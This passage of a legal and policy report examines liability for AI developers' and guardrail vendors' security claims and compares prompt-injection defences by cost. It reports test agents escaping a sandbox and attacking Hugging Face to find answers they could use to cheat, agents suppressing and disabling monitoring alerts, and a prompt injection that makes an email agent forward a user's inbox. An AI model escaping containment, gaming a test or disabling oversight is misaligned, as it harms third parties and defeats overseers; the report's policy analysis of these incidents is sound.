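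The European Union also protects consumers and businesses separately, consumers through its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and businesses through Directive 2006/114 on misleading advertising. Under the second directive, courts or regulators can require an advertiser to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. A guardrail vendor could therefore have to produce its test results before anyone has broken its product. Each country sets its own penalties, so the same advertisement could lead to a fine in one country and only an order to withdraw it in another.

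## Legal action over model developers' safety and security promises

Model developers make broader promises than guardrail vendors, whose claims usually concern one product and one number. Developers may promise, for example, that they test dangerous models in isolation or that a chatbot is safe for teenagers. Florida sued OpenAI over such promises in June 2026, and California sued it in November. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of either case by early December, so the states' allegations are still unproven.

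### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no route to the outside world. Agents built on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California says the incident involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

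The agents were apparently trying to do well on the test. According to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), OpenAI said the models were looking for information they could use to cheat. Hugging Face also thought they were looking for the test answers.

The agents acted outside their instructions without an attacker's help, so this was not a prompt injection. The case still matters for prompt injection because it may show how courts treat a developer's promises about safety, including promises about how well its agents resist attack.

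California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November under two laws. One, the state's Unfair Competition Law, bans business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent", and the state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even unintentionally. A practice can be unfair without involving a false statement.

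The second law concerns public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. It developed around hazards such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, but California courts have applied it more broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold the models. According to the state, OpenAI left safeguards off its experimental models, broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it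 learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

The state also accuses OpenAI of hiding how often this happens. OpenAI allegedly acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A company can usually keep an incident private unless a law requires disclosure or the omission makes another of its statements misleading. The gap between the two totals would be strong evidence of deception if OpenAI presented the 27 as a full count, but much weaker evidence if it presented them as examples or if the totals use different definitions.

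California wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000.

The total could be far higher if the court counted every copy of a misleading statement. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, a California court found about 275,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson, counting many brochures and other marketing materials individually. It imposed $344 million in penalties, which an appeals court reduced to $302 million. The FTC, by contrast, usually can't fine a company for a first deception.

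OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

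### Florida's case and the federal inquiry

Florida's suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users rather than escaped agents. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. It alleges deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices under the state's consumer-protection act, and a public nuisance. *Florida takes OpenAI to court claims ChatGPT endangers users* lists further claims of negligence, product liability and fraudulent misrepresentation.

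Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide, help people plan violence and foster addiction in children. The complaint opens with OpenAI's page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." OpenAI told NBC News that it has "industry leading protections" for minors.

Florida also objects that some advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Its evidence includes an international study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news had problems, but that study covered several companies' products. ChatGPT's chat page has long carried a notice that it can make mistakes, so the court may have to decide whether a notice inside a product corrects an impression that advertisements created earlier.

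Boone counts at least eight other states that had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users before California acted. After the Hugging Face incident, 15 states jointly demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The federal government is still gathering evidence. In October, CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC had confirmed an inquiry into possible consumer-protection violations, which began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony.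 Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC can issue a subpoena without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and it may close the inquiry without suing. But its interest in incidents and safeguards suggests that it is examining developers' practices as well as their advertising.

### Can a developer protect itself by admitting the risk?

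OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely to ever be fully solved. If a customer buys an agent after reading that warning and an injection then hijacks it, the customer will struggle to show that OpenAI promised otherwise. A developer could therefore avoid a deception case by publishing an honest warning, without making its agent any safer.

A warning protects a developer only against legal claims that contradict it. OpenAI could admit that some prompt injections will succeed and still be liable for falsely saying that it monitors every agent. California also uses OpenAI's warnings against it, arguing that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

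A government can also argue that inadequate security is unfair whatever the company said about it. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. California and Florida have their own unfairness rules, and California courts disagree about which test to use in consumer cases.

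Suppose a developer sells an email agent with a clear warning, and a hostile message makes the agent forward a user's inbox to a stranger. The developer can argue that the user could have avoided the harm by not connecting the inbox. But the people who wrote to that inbox never saw the warning and had no say in the decision to connect it.

The developer could have added a deterministic check on recipients, which would cost $2 million a year and prevent $5 million in losses. It could also have rebuilt the agent around a separation architecture, which would prevent another $3 million in losses but make the agent so much less useful that customers would lose $20 million. On these figures, leaving out the check is probably the only unfair omission. An unfairness case is therefore more likely to force developers to adopt cheap precautions than to redesign their products.

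Courts have accepted this theory for ordinary computer security. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computers three times and stole customers' card details. The FTC alleged that Wyndham used easily guessed passwords and lacked basic firewalls. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the FTC's power over unfair practices covers cybersecurity and let the case proceed. Wyndham then settled.

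The remedy has been harder to defend. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" security programme, because it didn't specify what the company had to do or stop doing. An order about AI agents would face the same objection unless it specified measures, such as limits on which tools an agent may call after reading text from an untrusted source.

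A developer could also reply, as OpenAI did, that its competitors have the same problem. That is relevant, because a court can't expect a company to use a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. But a common practice can still be unreasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case, a storm sank barges whose tugboats had no working radios for weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held the tugs' owner liable because radios were cheap and plainly useful.

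The intrusion at Cline shows what evidence a regulator might look for. The company left a researcher's warning unanswered for more than five weeks, then removed the vulnerable agent within half an hour. The delay and the easy fix would help an unfairness case, but substantial injury would be difficult to prove because there is no known theft of user data.

In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on 12 November, four nonprofits go much further, asking a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from continuing dangerous AI development. They quote the companies' leaders on the risks, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The nonprofits believe these warnings, so their case depends on the danger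 itself.

Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits are private plaintiffs, who can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Even if they meet this requirement, a court may hesitate to halt a whole industry under a general law on business practices.

### Promises too vague to be false

Many safety statements describe a company's values or hopes. The table compares some of the statements at issue in the two state lawsuits. It gives California's summary of the sandbox promise, but a court would need OpenAI's exact words.

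| Statement | Who cites it | What could prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Florida | Very little, because it describes a priority |
| ChatGPT is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Florida | Poor results on expert tasks, unless the court considers it puffery |
| ChatGPT's agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data-science tasks | Florida | A repeat of the test |
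| OpenAI tests models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring | California | Network logs, alerts and staff messages |
| A fifth of computing power will go to controlling very capable AI | Florida | Records of computing use |

The last promise dates from 2023 and appears in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. OpenAI's original announcement limited the promise to 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total, so OpenAI could keep its promise and still disappoint anyone who remembered only the percentage. Florida would also have to show that the promise affected consumers, which could be difficult because few people choose a chatbot based on the size of its developer's research team.

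"Robust monitoring" is a better target for a lawsuit. The phrase sets no minimum standard, so OpenAI can argue that imperfect monitoring was still robust. But if hundreds of agents attacked another company for two and a half days and OpenAI found out from the victim, a court could reasonably decide that the monitoring was not robust in any ordinary sense of the word. The promise could also matter to a business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its own systems.

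Regulators can make a company's commitments more precise before anything goes wrong. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California's attorney general signed a binding agreement with it that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One of these required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. An investigator can check whether the committee met and what it reviewed without establishing what customers understood. However, the state had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed its approval, which most developers will never need.

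### Could lawsuits make developers publish less?

Some of the evidence in these cases comes from the developers' own publications. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites OpenAI research, published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company whose research is quoted in a complaint may publish less of it.

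There is some precedent for companies disclosing less when their public statements create legal risk. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that consumer-protection law could apply to the press releases and letters in which Nike defended conditions at its suppliers' factories. Nike then withheld its corporate responsibility report for 2002. It settled the case in 2003 and resumed reporting in 2005, with a report that listed more than 700 supplier factories. One company's reaction is limited evidence, but it shows that the worry is realistic.

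After Bonta opened his investigation in September, OpenAI published both of the findings he cites, so the threat of a lawsuit did not stop it from releasing unflattering research. If California is right, though, the company withheld details of individual incidents, which outsiders need to judge how serious the failures were.

Deception law gives a developer little reason to hide an accurate but unfavourable test result, because a company that reports a 5% attack success rate and describes the test honestly has not deceived anyone. Unfairness and nuisance claims give it a stronger reason, because a published failure can prove that the company knew about a risk and did too little.

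If liability depends on what a company knew, developers have an incentive not to test their models. Suppose two developers' agents each fail 5% of adaptive attacks, but only one developer runs the test and publishes the result. That developer faces more legal risk than the one that never tested. A court can reduce this incentive by also asking what the second developer should have known. California makes that kind of argument when it faults OpenAI for inadequate monitoring as well as for ignoring warnings.

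Legislators can also require disclosure, so that careful developers don't face the risk alone. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report certain critical incidents to the state. It bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Because the law focuses on catastrophe, it doesn't cover most prompt injections, such as one that makes an agent leak a single customer's inbox.

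Aviation offers a model for less serious incidents. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI regulator could waive penalties for incidents that developers report promptly, while keeping its power to order repairs. The waiver would have to exclude companies that had ignored warnings. Otherwise, a developer could leave a known flaw in place and escape a penalty by reporting the attack that followed.

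## Fraud law: false statements to government buyers and investors

A vendor can break consumer-protection law with a claim it believes, and the FTC usually can't fine it for a first offence. Fraud is harder to prove, because the government or an investor must usually show that the speaker knew a statement was false or consciously took a serious risk that it was. But the penalties are much heavier. A company that loses may owe several times what its customer paid, and its managers can go to prison.

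The main fraud law for companies that sell to the US government is the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly makes false claims for payment from federal funds. *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) puts the potential value of federal AI contracts at about $4.6 billion in fiscal 2023, up from $356 million a year earlier.

### What the government has to prove

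A case starts with a claim, which is any request for federal money, such as an invoice. The U.S. Code's *False claims* also includes some requests to people who spend federal money on the government's behalf, so it could cover an invoice for a guardrail that a city council buys with a federal grant. A vendor that sells through a reseller is also liable if it causes the reseller to submit a false claim.

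The claim must be false or fraudulent. An invoice for 100 licences is plainly false if the vendor delivered 80. An invoice for a guardrail probably won't mention attack success rates, but it can still be fraudulent if the vendor lied to win the contract. It can also be misleading because of what the vendor left out. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a clinic billed the government for mental-health treatment using codes that implied qualified staff, although many lacked the required licences. The Supreme Court held that half-truths like this can make a claim false.

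The vendor must also have acted "knowingly", which covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this element depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim. A vendor therefore can't escape liability by showing that someone else could honestly have read the contract differently.

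A vendor that trusted a good score from a static test has therefore made an honest mistake, even if the FTC could still sue it for lacking substantiation. The mistake is no longer honest if its engineers warn that an adaptive attack would probably succeed and managers cancel the test to avoid finding out. SuperValu describes deliberate ignorance in almost those terms, as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and avoiding steps to check it. Vendors so have less reason to avoid testing than they would if the law punished only actual knowledge, though a vendor that never suspected a problem is still safe from a fraud claim.

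Large companies may also have a defence under *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), in which an appeals court held that the government can't prove knowledge just by adding together what different employees innocently knew. If a tester knows the guardrail fails but not what the contract promises, and a salesperson knows only the promise, the government needs more evidence, such as an email between them.

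Finally, the falsehood must be material, meaning it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. The FTC presumes that an explicit claim is material, but in *Escobar* the Supreme Court made the test "demanding" for False Claims Act cases. The Court said that calling a requirement a condition of payment doesn't automatically make it material. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Approves Implied False Certification Theory* explains that showing the government could have refused to pay isn't enough either, and that the Act doesn't punish "garden-variety" breaches of contract.

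A defendant found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The penalty was originally $5,000 to $10,000, and by 2025 inflation adjustments had raised it to between $14,308 and $28,619. A company may owe only double the loss if it reports its own violation within 30 days of learning of it, before any case begins, and cooperates fully.

### Why employees bring these cases

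Anyone with evidence of a false claim can sue on the government's behalf in a qui tam suit. The person files the complaint secretly and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. Under the U.S. Code, the whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages.

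These rewards matter for guardrails because the best evidence of fraud is usually inside the company. An FTC investigator can read an advertisement but may not know about a failed test, while the engineer who ran it does. A court will normally dismiss a whistleblower's suit if its allegations are already in the news media or certain federal reports, unless the government objects or the whistleblower adds important information of their own. So someone who only reads that researchers have broken a guardrail probably can't collect a reward for suing its vendor.

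Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that whistleblowers are using AI to search public data for possible False Claims Act cases, which has led to a surge in complaints and exposed more companies to allegations that may be false.

### Cisco's surveillance software

The first known settlement over an insecure product concerned Cisco's Video Surveillance Manager, which controlled security cameras. Its federal customers included the Secret Service and the armed forces. James Glenn, who worked for a Cisco distributor in Denmark, said intruders could exploit the software to switch off cameras, delete footage and get past door locks.

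According to Dinsmore's *First False Claims Act Settlement Over Flawed Cybersecurity Could Be a Harbinger*, Glenn says he sent Cisco a detailed report in October 2008. The distributor dismissed him a few months later. He called the dismissal retaliation, while the distributor attributed it to a budget cut. He sued in 2011, and the case stayed secret for eight years.

The states that joined the case contended that Cisco learned of vulnerabilities even earlier, by May 2008, but published no security advisory until July 2013 (NAAG, *Multistate Cisco Systems Settlement Agreement*, 2019). Cisco replied that a guide it released in 2009 had addressed the problem.

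Glenn argued that by selling the software to agencies, Cisco implied that it met federal security standards, and that the software's flaws made it worthless. He didn't rely on a specific promise that nobody could hack it. Dinsmore calls the second claim extreme and says it was uncertain whether breaking the standards was enough for liability. No court settled either point. In 2019 Cisco agreed to pay $8.6 million without admitting fault, and about a fifth went to Glenn. Cisco's chief legal officer called the payment "in effect, a partial refund" (CRN, *Cisco Settles Video Surveillance Software Vulnerability Lawsuit For $8.6M*). Security Today (2019) reported that there was no allegation or evidence that anyone had gained unauthorised access.

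### Illumina's sequencing machines

Illumina sold federal agencies machines that read DNA. The government's case against the company is closer to one about a guardrail warranty because the allegations included explicit false statements. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that Illumina falsely said its software met cybersecurity standards, including some from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. The government also alleged that the company knew it had too few people and resources working on product security and failed to correct design features that created vulnerabilities.

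Illumina denied the allegations but paid $9.8 million to settle in 2025, including $1.9 million to Erica Lenore, a former director at the company who had brought the case. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Illumina, the government contended that the claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". On this reasoning, an agency that pays for a secure machine and gets an insecure one loses money when it pays, even if no hacker ever finds the flaw. The same reasoning would let the government sue over a guardrail without tracing a leak to a particular injection.

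Neither settlement binds a court. They show what the government is willing to allege and what companies will pay to avoid a trial.

### Cybersecurity cases in 2026

No public False Claims Act case appears to concern prompt injection or the security of an AI product. There may be a case under seal, as Glenn's was for eight years.

The 2026 cybersecurity settlements mostly involve companies accused of failing to meet security requirements in their own government contracts. In June, the defence contractor LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144. The National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports that the company had given its own cybersecurity a perfect score of 110, while an independent audit gave it a negative score. In September, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay slightly over $2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over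 $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026).

The largest settlement came in November, when the aerospace company ILC Dover and an affiliate agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that they failed to meet requirements in contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M to Settle Whistleblower-Originated* (Smoak, 2026) attributes the case to a whistleblower. ILC Dover's parent company told Starks (2026) that it had fixed the problems before settling and did not admit liability (*Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*).

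LOGZONE's case is the most useful comparison for AI vendors. A company that grades itself produces a specific number that a later test can contradict. A guardrail vendor takes the same risk when it reports a 1% attack success rate on a government questionnaire.

Cybersecurity is still a small part of False Claims Act enforcement. Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026) counts nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, worth $52 million out of a record $6.8 billion, or less than 1%. But ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* counts only 15 in total, so most came in that year.

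### What a $2 million guardrail could cost its vendor

Suppose a federal agency buys a guardrail for $2 million, billed in 24 equal monthly invoices. The vendor warrants in the contract that the product blocks prompt injections. A month before signing, the vendor's testers got past it in 60 of 100 scenarios, and the executive who signed the contract had read their report.

If a court finds the guardrail worthless, the government's loss is the full $2 million, which the court triples to $6 million. Penalties on 24 invoices add between $343,392 and $686,856. The vendor would owe about $6.3 million to $6.7 million, plus the whistleblower's reasonable legal costs if one brought the case.

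The table shows how the total changes if the vendor learned of the failure only after a year, or if the product had some value.

| Finding | Loss | Tripled | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless, and the vendor knew before signing | $2.0m | $6.0m | $0.34m–$0.69m | $6.3m–$6.7m |
| Worthless, but the vendor learned after 12 invoices | $1.0m | $3.0m | $0.17m–$0.34m | $3.2m–$3.3m |
| Worth $1.5m, and the vendor knew before signing | $0.5m | $1.5m | $0.34m–$0.69m | $1.8m–$2.2m |

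The last row is the most realistic. In *Absher v. Momence Meadows Nursing Center* (2014), an appeals court held that poor services are not worthless just because they are worth less than the price. A guardrail that stops only copied attacks still has some value, so the government would do better to argue about the size of the loss. For example, it could show that an honestly described product sells for $1.5 million, or that the agency would have needed only a cheaper one.

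Settlements also tend to be smaller than the legal maximum. Illumina paid about 2.3 times the $4.3 million designated as restitution in its agreement. At that ratio, a $2 million loss would cost the vendor about $4.6 million and a $500,000 loss about $1.1 million. Even the smaller payment is much worse for a vendor than Workado's settlement with the FTC, which required no payment.

### "The government knew"

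The vendor's best defence is that the agency understood the risk and paid anyway. Under *Escobar*, if the government pays a claim in full despite actual knowledge that the vendor violated a requirement, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement wasn't material. If federal agencies had published warnings like David C's, telling buyers that no product can stop every prompt injection, the vendor would argue that nobody who had read them could have taken its warranty literally, and that 24 payments prove the warranty didn't matter to the agency.

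This would be a good defence if the guardrail had missed 2% of attacks. The agency knew that some would get through, so a promise to "block" injections might reasonably mean blocking nearly all of them. The defence is much weaker for a product that failed in 60 of 100 scenarios, because a general warning that any guardrail can be bypassed doesn't tell a buyer how often this one fails. *Escobar* also requires actual knowledge of the violation, and the agency never saw the vendor's tests.

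The warnings could even help the government. An agency that knows most products are weak has more reason to pay extra for one with a warranty, which makes the warranty more important to its decision. A vendor that read the same warnings before giving an unqualified promise would also struggle to claim it didn't realise the promise was risky.

The defence would become strong if the vendor had sent its test report to the agency and the agency had kept paying. The states' settlement with Cisco fits this distinction, because the states treated sales as false only until Cisco published its advisory about the flaws. The Illumina case is less reassuring for vendors. The Food and Drug Administration publicly warned about vulnerabilities in one of the two Illumina programs in June 2022, yet the government contended that claims up to September 2023 were false. Illumina settled, so no court decided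 whether the warning should have ended its liability earlier.

Even an agency that had the test report might have a good reason to keep paying, such as needing some protection until it could replace the product. In *United States ex rel. Campie v. Gilead Sciences* (2017), an appeals court let a case proceed even though the government had continued to pay for drugs after learning of problems at the manufacturer. However, Covington's *The Essence of the Bargain* (2026) suggests that a more recent Supreme Court decision could help defendants argue for a stricter test, close to asking whether the government would have refused the deal if it had known the truth. The vendor could then point out that the agency had no better guardrail to buy. Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro write in *Escobar at Ten* that the *Escobar* decision still baffles courts and litigants, so neither side could be confident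 of winning on this point.

A contract that sets a measured limit on the attack success rate would remove much of the uncertainty. If the vendor certifies a rate below 5% when its own tests show 60%, general warnings about prompt injection are not a defense.

### What companies tell investors about AI

A guardrail start-up may raise money from investors before it has any government customers, and lying to those investors is also fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces American securities law through civil cases, and the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. Most of their AI cases so far concern the simplest form of AI washing, in which the company did not have the AI it described.

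In March 2024, the SEC settled with two investment advisers. Delphia said it used its clients' data to train AI that helped choose investments, but it had not built that capability. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not have to prove that either company knew its statements were false, as fraud law generally requires, because the rules it used against these advisers also cover negligence.

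Neither case has much bearing on security. A guardrail vendor usually does have a working detector, so the dispute would be about how well it works.

Presto Automation is a closer comparison. It sold a voice assistant that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors that this eliminated the need for human order-taking. In January 2025, the SEC found that most orders needed help from people, many of them working overseas, and that Presto had not disclosed its first assistant's use of another company's technology. The product was real, but the company overstated what it could do without help. A vendor would do something similar if it told investors that its guardrail stopped attacks automatically when employees were reviewing most of the alarms. Presto paid no penalty, because of its finances and its cooperation.

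The prosecution of Albert Saniger shows when exaggeration can become a crime. Saniger founded Nate, whose app was supposed to use AI to complete online purchases, and raised more than $40 million. In April 2025, prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. They alleged that the app completed effectively none of the purchases automatically, that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand, and that he hid this from investors. Prosecutors in a criminal case must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, so the alleged concealment matters as much as the alleged exaggeration. Equivalent evidence against a guardrail company would show that an executive saw a failed test, ordered staff to keep it quiet and then told investors that the product blocked 99% of attacks.

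The wire fraud law, which covers schemes to get money through false statements sent electronically, also applies to lies told to customers. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to show that the victim suffered an economic loss, as long as the lie was material. A vendor that forged a test report to win a contract could therefore be guilty even if the guardrail was worth what the buyer paid.

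### SolarWinds and the security statement

The SEC's most direct case about security claims was against SolarWinds and did not involve AI. Thousands of companies and government agencies used SolarWinds software to manage their networks, and Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in it. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors for years about how well SolarWinds protected itself.

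In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts, whose general praise of the company's security he considered puffery. But he allowed the SEC to pursue fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which was addressed to customers but also available to investors. The statement said that SolarWinds enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required, while internal documents described serious failures in both.

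The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and can't bring it again. It said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The case never went to trial, and in 2024 the court ruled only that the allegations, if true, could amount to fraud. The withdrawal probably makes another SEC case of this kind less likely for now, but it doesn't stop shareholders from suing. SolarWinds paid $26 million in 2022 to settle with its shareholders.

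An AI vendor's riskiest security statements are specific descriptions of its practices. If its website says that outside experts attack every new version before release, but its records show that they tested only the first, the government doesn't need to establish how many prompt injections the product stops to show that the statement was false.

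## What each option costs and how the options affect one another

A false security claim can cost a buyer money even if no attack succeeds, because the buyer may pay for the wrong defence. A simple model of one organisation's yearly costs shows how expensive that mistake could be. Prosecution and public research funding change the model's inputs, so they aren't included as separate choices.

### One organisation's yearly costs

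All the inputs are illustrative. An organisation runs one million agent tasks a year, and attackers target 100 of them. Each successful attack costs $50,000, and 30% succeed if there is no defence. The yearly total for any choice is

total = cost of the defence + value of lost tasks + (attacks × success rate × loss per success)

With no defence, if 30% of 100 attacks succeed and each success causes a $50,000 loss, the total loss is $1.5 million. A guardrail costs $400,000 and cuts the success rate to 10% in tests, but the rate rises to 27% if attackers adapt to it.

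With a separation architecture, 1% of attacks succeed, but the agent completes seven percentage points fewer tasks. Out of a million tasks, that is 70,000 fewer, which at $10 each is a loss of $700,000. The architecture also needs $180,000 of extra computing. If computing normally costs ten cents a task, the lost tasks and extra computing roughly match CaMeL's results on AgentDojo.

| Choice | Successful attacks | Loss from attacks | Cost of defence, including lost tasks | Total |
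|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30 | $1.50m | None | $1.50m |
| Guardrail, as tested | 10 | $0.50m | $0.40m | $0.90m |
| Guardrail, after attackers adapt | 27 | $1.35m | $0.40m | $1.75m |
| Separation architecture | 1 | $0.05m | $0.88m | $0.93m |

The guardrail costs $30,000 less than separation if it works as well as it did in the test. If attackers adapt, it costs $820,000 more than separation and $250,000 more than buying nothing. A buyer who puts the chance of attackers adapting above about 4% should expect separation to cost less than the guardrail. The guardrail has a lower expected cost than no defence until that chance reaches about 71%.

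### Where the ranking changes

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time if attackers don't adapt. Each false alarm costs $10 because it blocks a harmless task.

| Input | Value in the example | Separation beats the guardrail if it is | No defence beats the guardrail if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate against the guardrail | 10% | Above 10.6% | Above 22% |
| Attacks a year | 100 | 107 or more | Below 40 |
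| Loss per successful attack | $50,000 | Above about $53,300 | Below $20,000 |
| Guardrail's false-alarm rate | 0% | Above 0.3% | Above 6% |
| Tasks lost to separation | 7 points | Below 6.7 points | Not relevant |

At a rate of 1%, false alarms would add about $100,000 a year to the guardrail's cost and make separation the cheaper choice. However, the cost model leaves out the staff who write policies and label data for a separation architecture. At that false-alarm rate, separation would stay cheaper than the guardrail only if this work cost less than about $70,000 a year. It would stay cheaper than having no defence as long as the work cost less than $570,000 a year.

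Separation is worth buying here only if it lowers the agent's task completion rate by less than 12.7 percentage points. In its AgentDojo test with GPT-4o, FIDES's completion rate was 34 points lower than an ordinary agent's. A loss that large would raise the cost of separation to $3.63 million, more than twice the cost of having no defence.

The 1% success rate is also uncertain. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested 649 attacks that had all succeeded against an undefended agent. Isolating the agent's tools cut the success rate to 0.31%, but the test was static. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents. One architectural defence cut the success rate of attacks passed between agents from 31% to 2.8%, and another cut that of indirect injection from 43% to 9.5%. If 9.5% of attacks succeeded, separation would cost about $1.36 million, which is still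 less than having no defence.

The success rate of attacks on an undefended model has changed faster than any other input. In July 2025, the research paper *PromptArmor* (2025) reported a 55% rate against an agent running GPT-4.1, which would mean a yearly loss of $2.75 million. A year later, Anthropic reported 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. At that rate the yearly loss would be $100,000, and both defences would cost more than they saved. A guardrail that stops two-thirds of otherwise successful attacks pays for itself only if the undefended rate is above 12%, and separation only if it is above 18.6%. A buyer should therefore consider a more resistant model first, though Anthropic's rate comes from a benchmark and new kinds of attack could succeed more often.

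The $50,000 loss per successful injection is an average, and a few very large losses could account for most of it. A headline in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at a record $5 million. If one successful injection in 100 caused a breach of that size and the rest did no harm, the average would be $50,000. The organisation's chance of at least one such breach each year would be 26% with no defence, 10% with the guardrail as tested and 1% with separation. A company that couldn't survive a $5 million loss has good reason to pay the extra $30,000 for separation.

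Few organisations could confidently fill in this model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that only 18 of 92 papers on defences reported security, speed, usefulness and cost together.

### Comparing the three options

Public research funding could make separation less costly. If a £10 million programme, about $13 million, cut the loss in task completion from seven percentage points to five, each organisation like this one would save $200,000 a year. The programme would pay for itself within a year if 65 of them adopted the improved design, but adoption isn't guaranteed, as CHERI shows.

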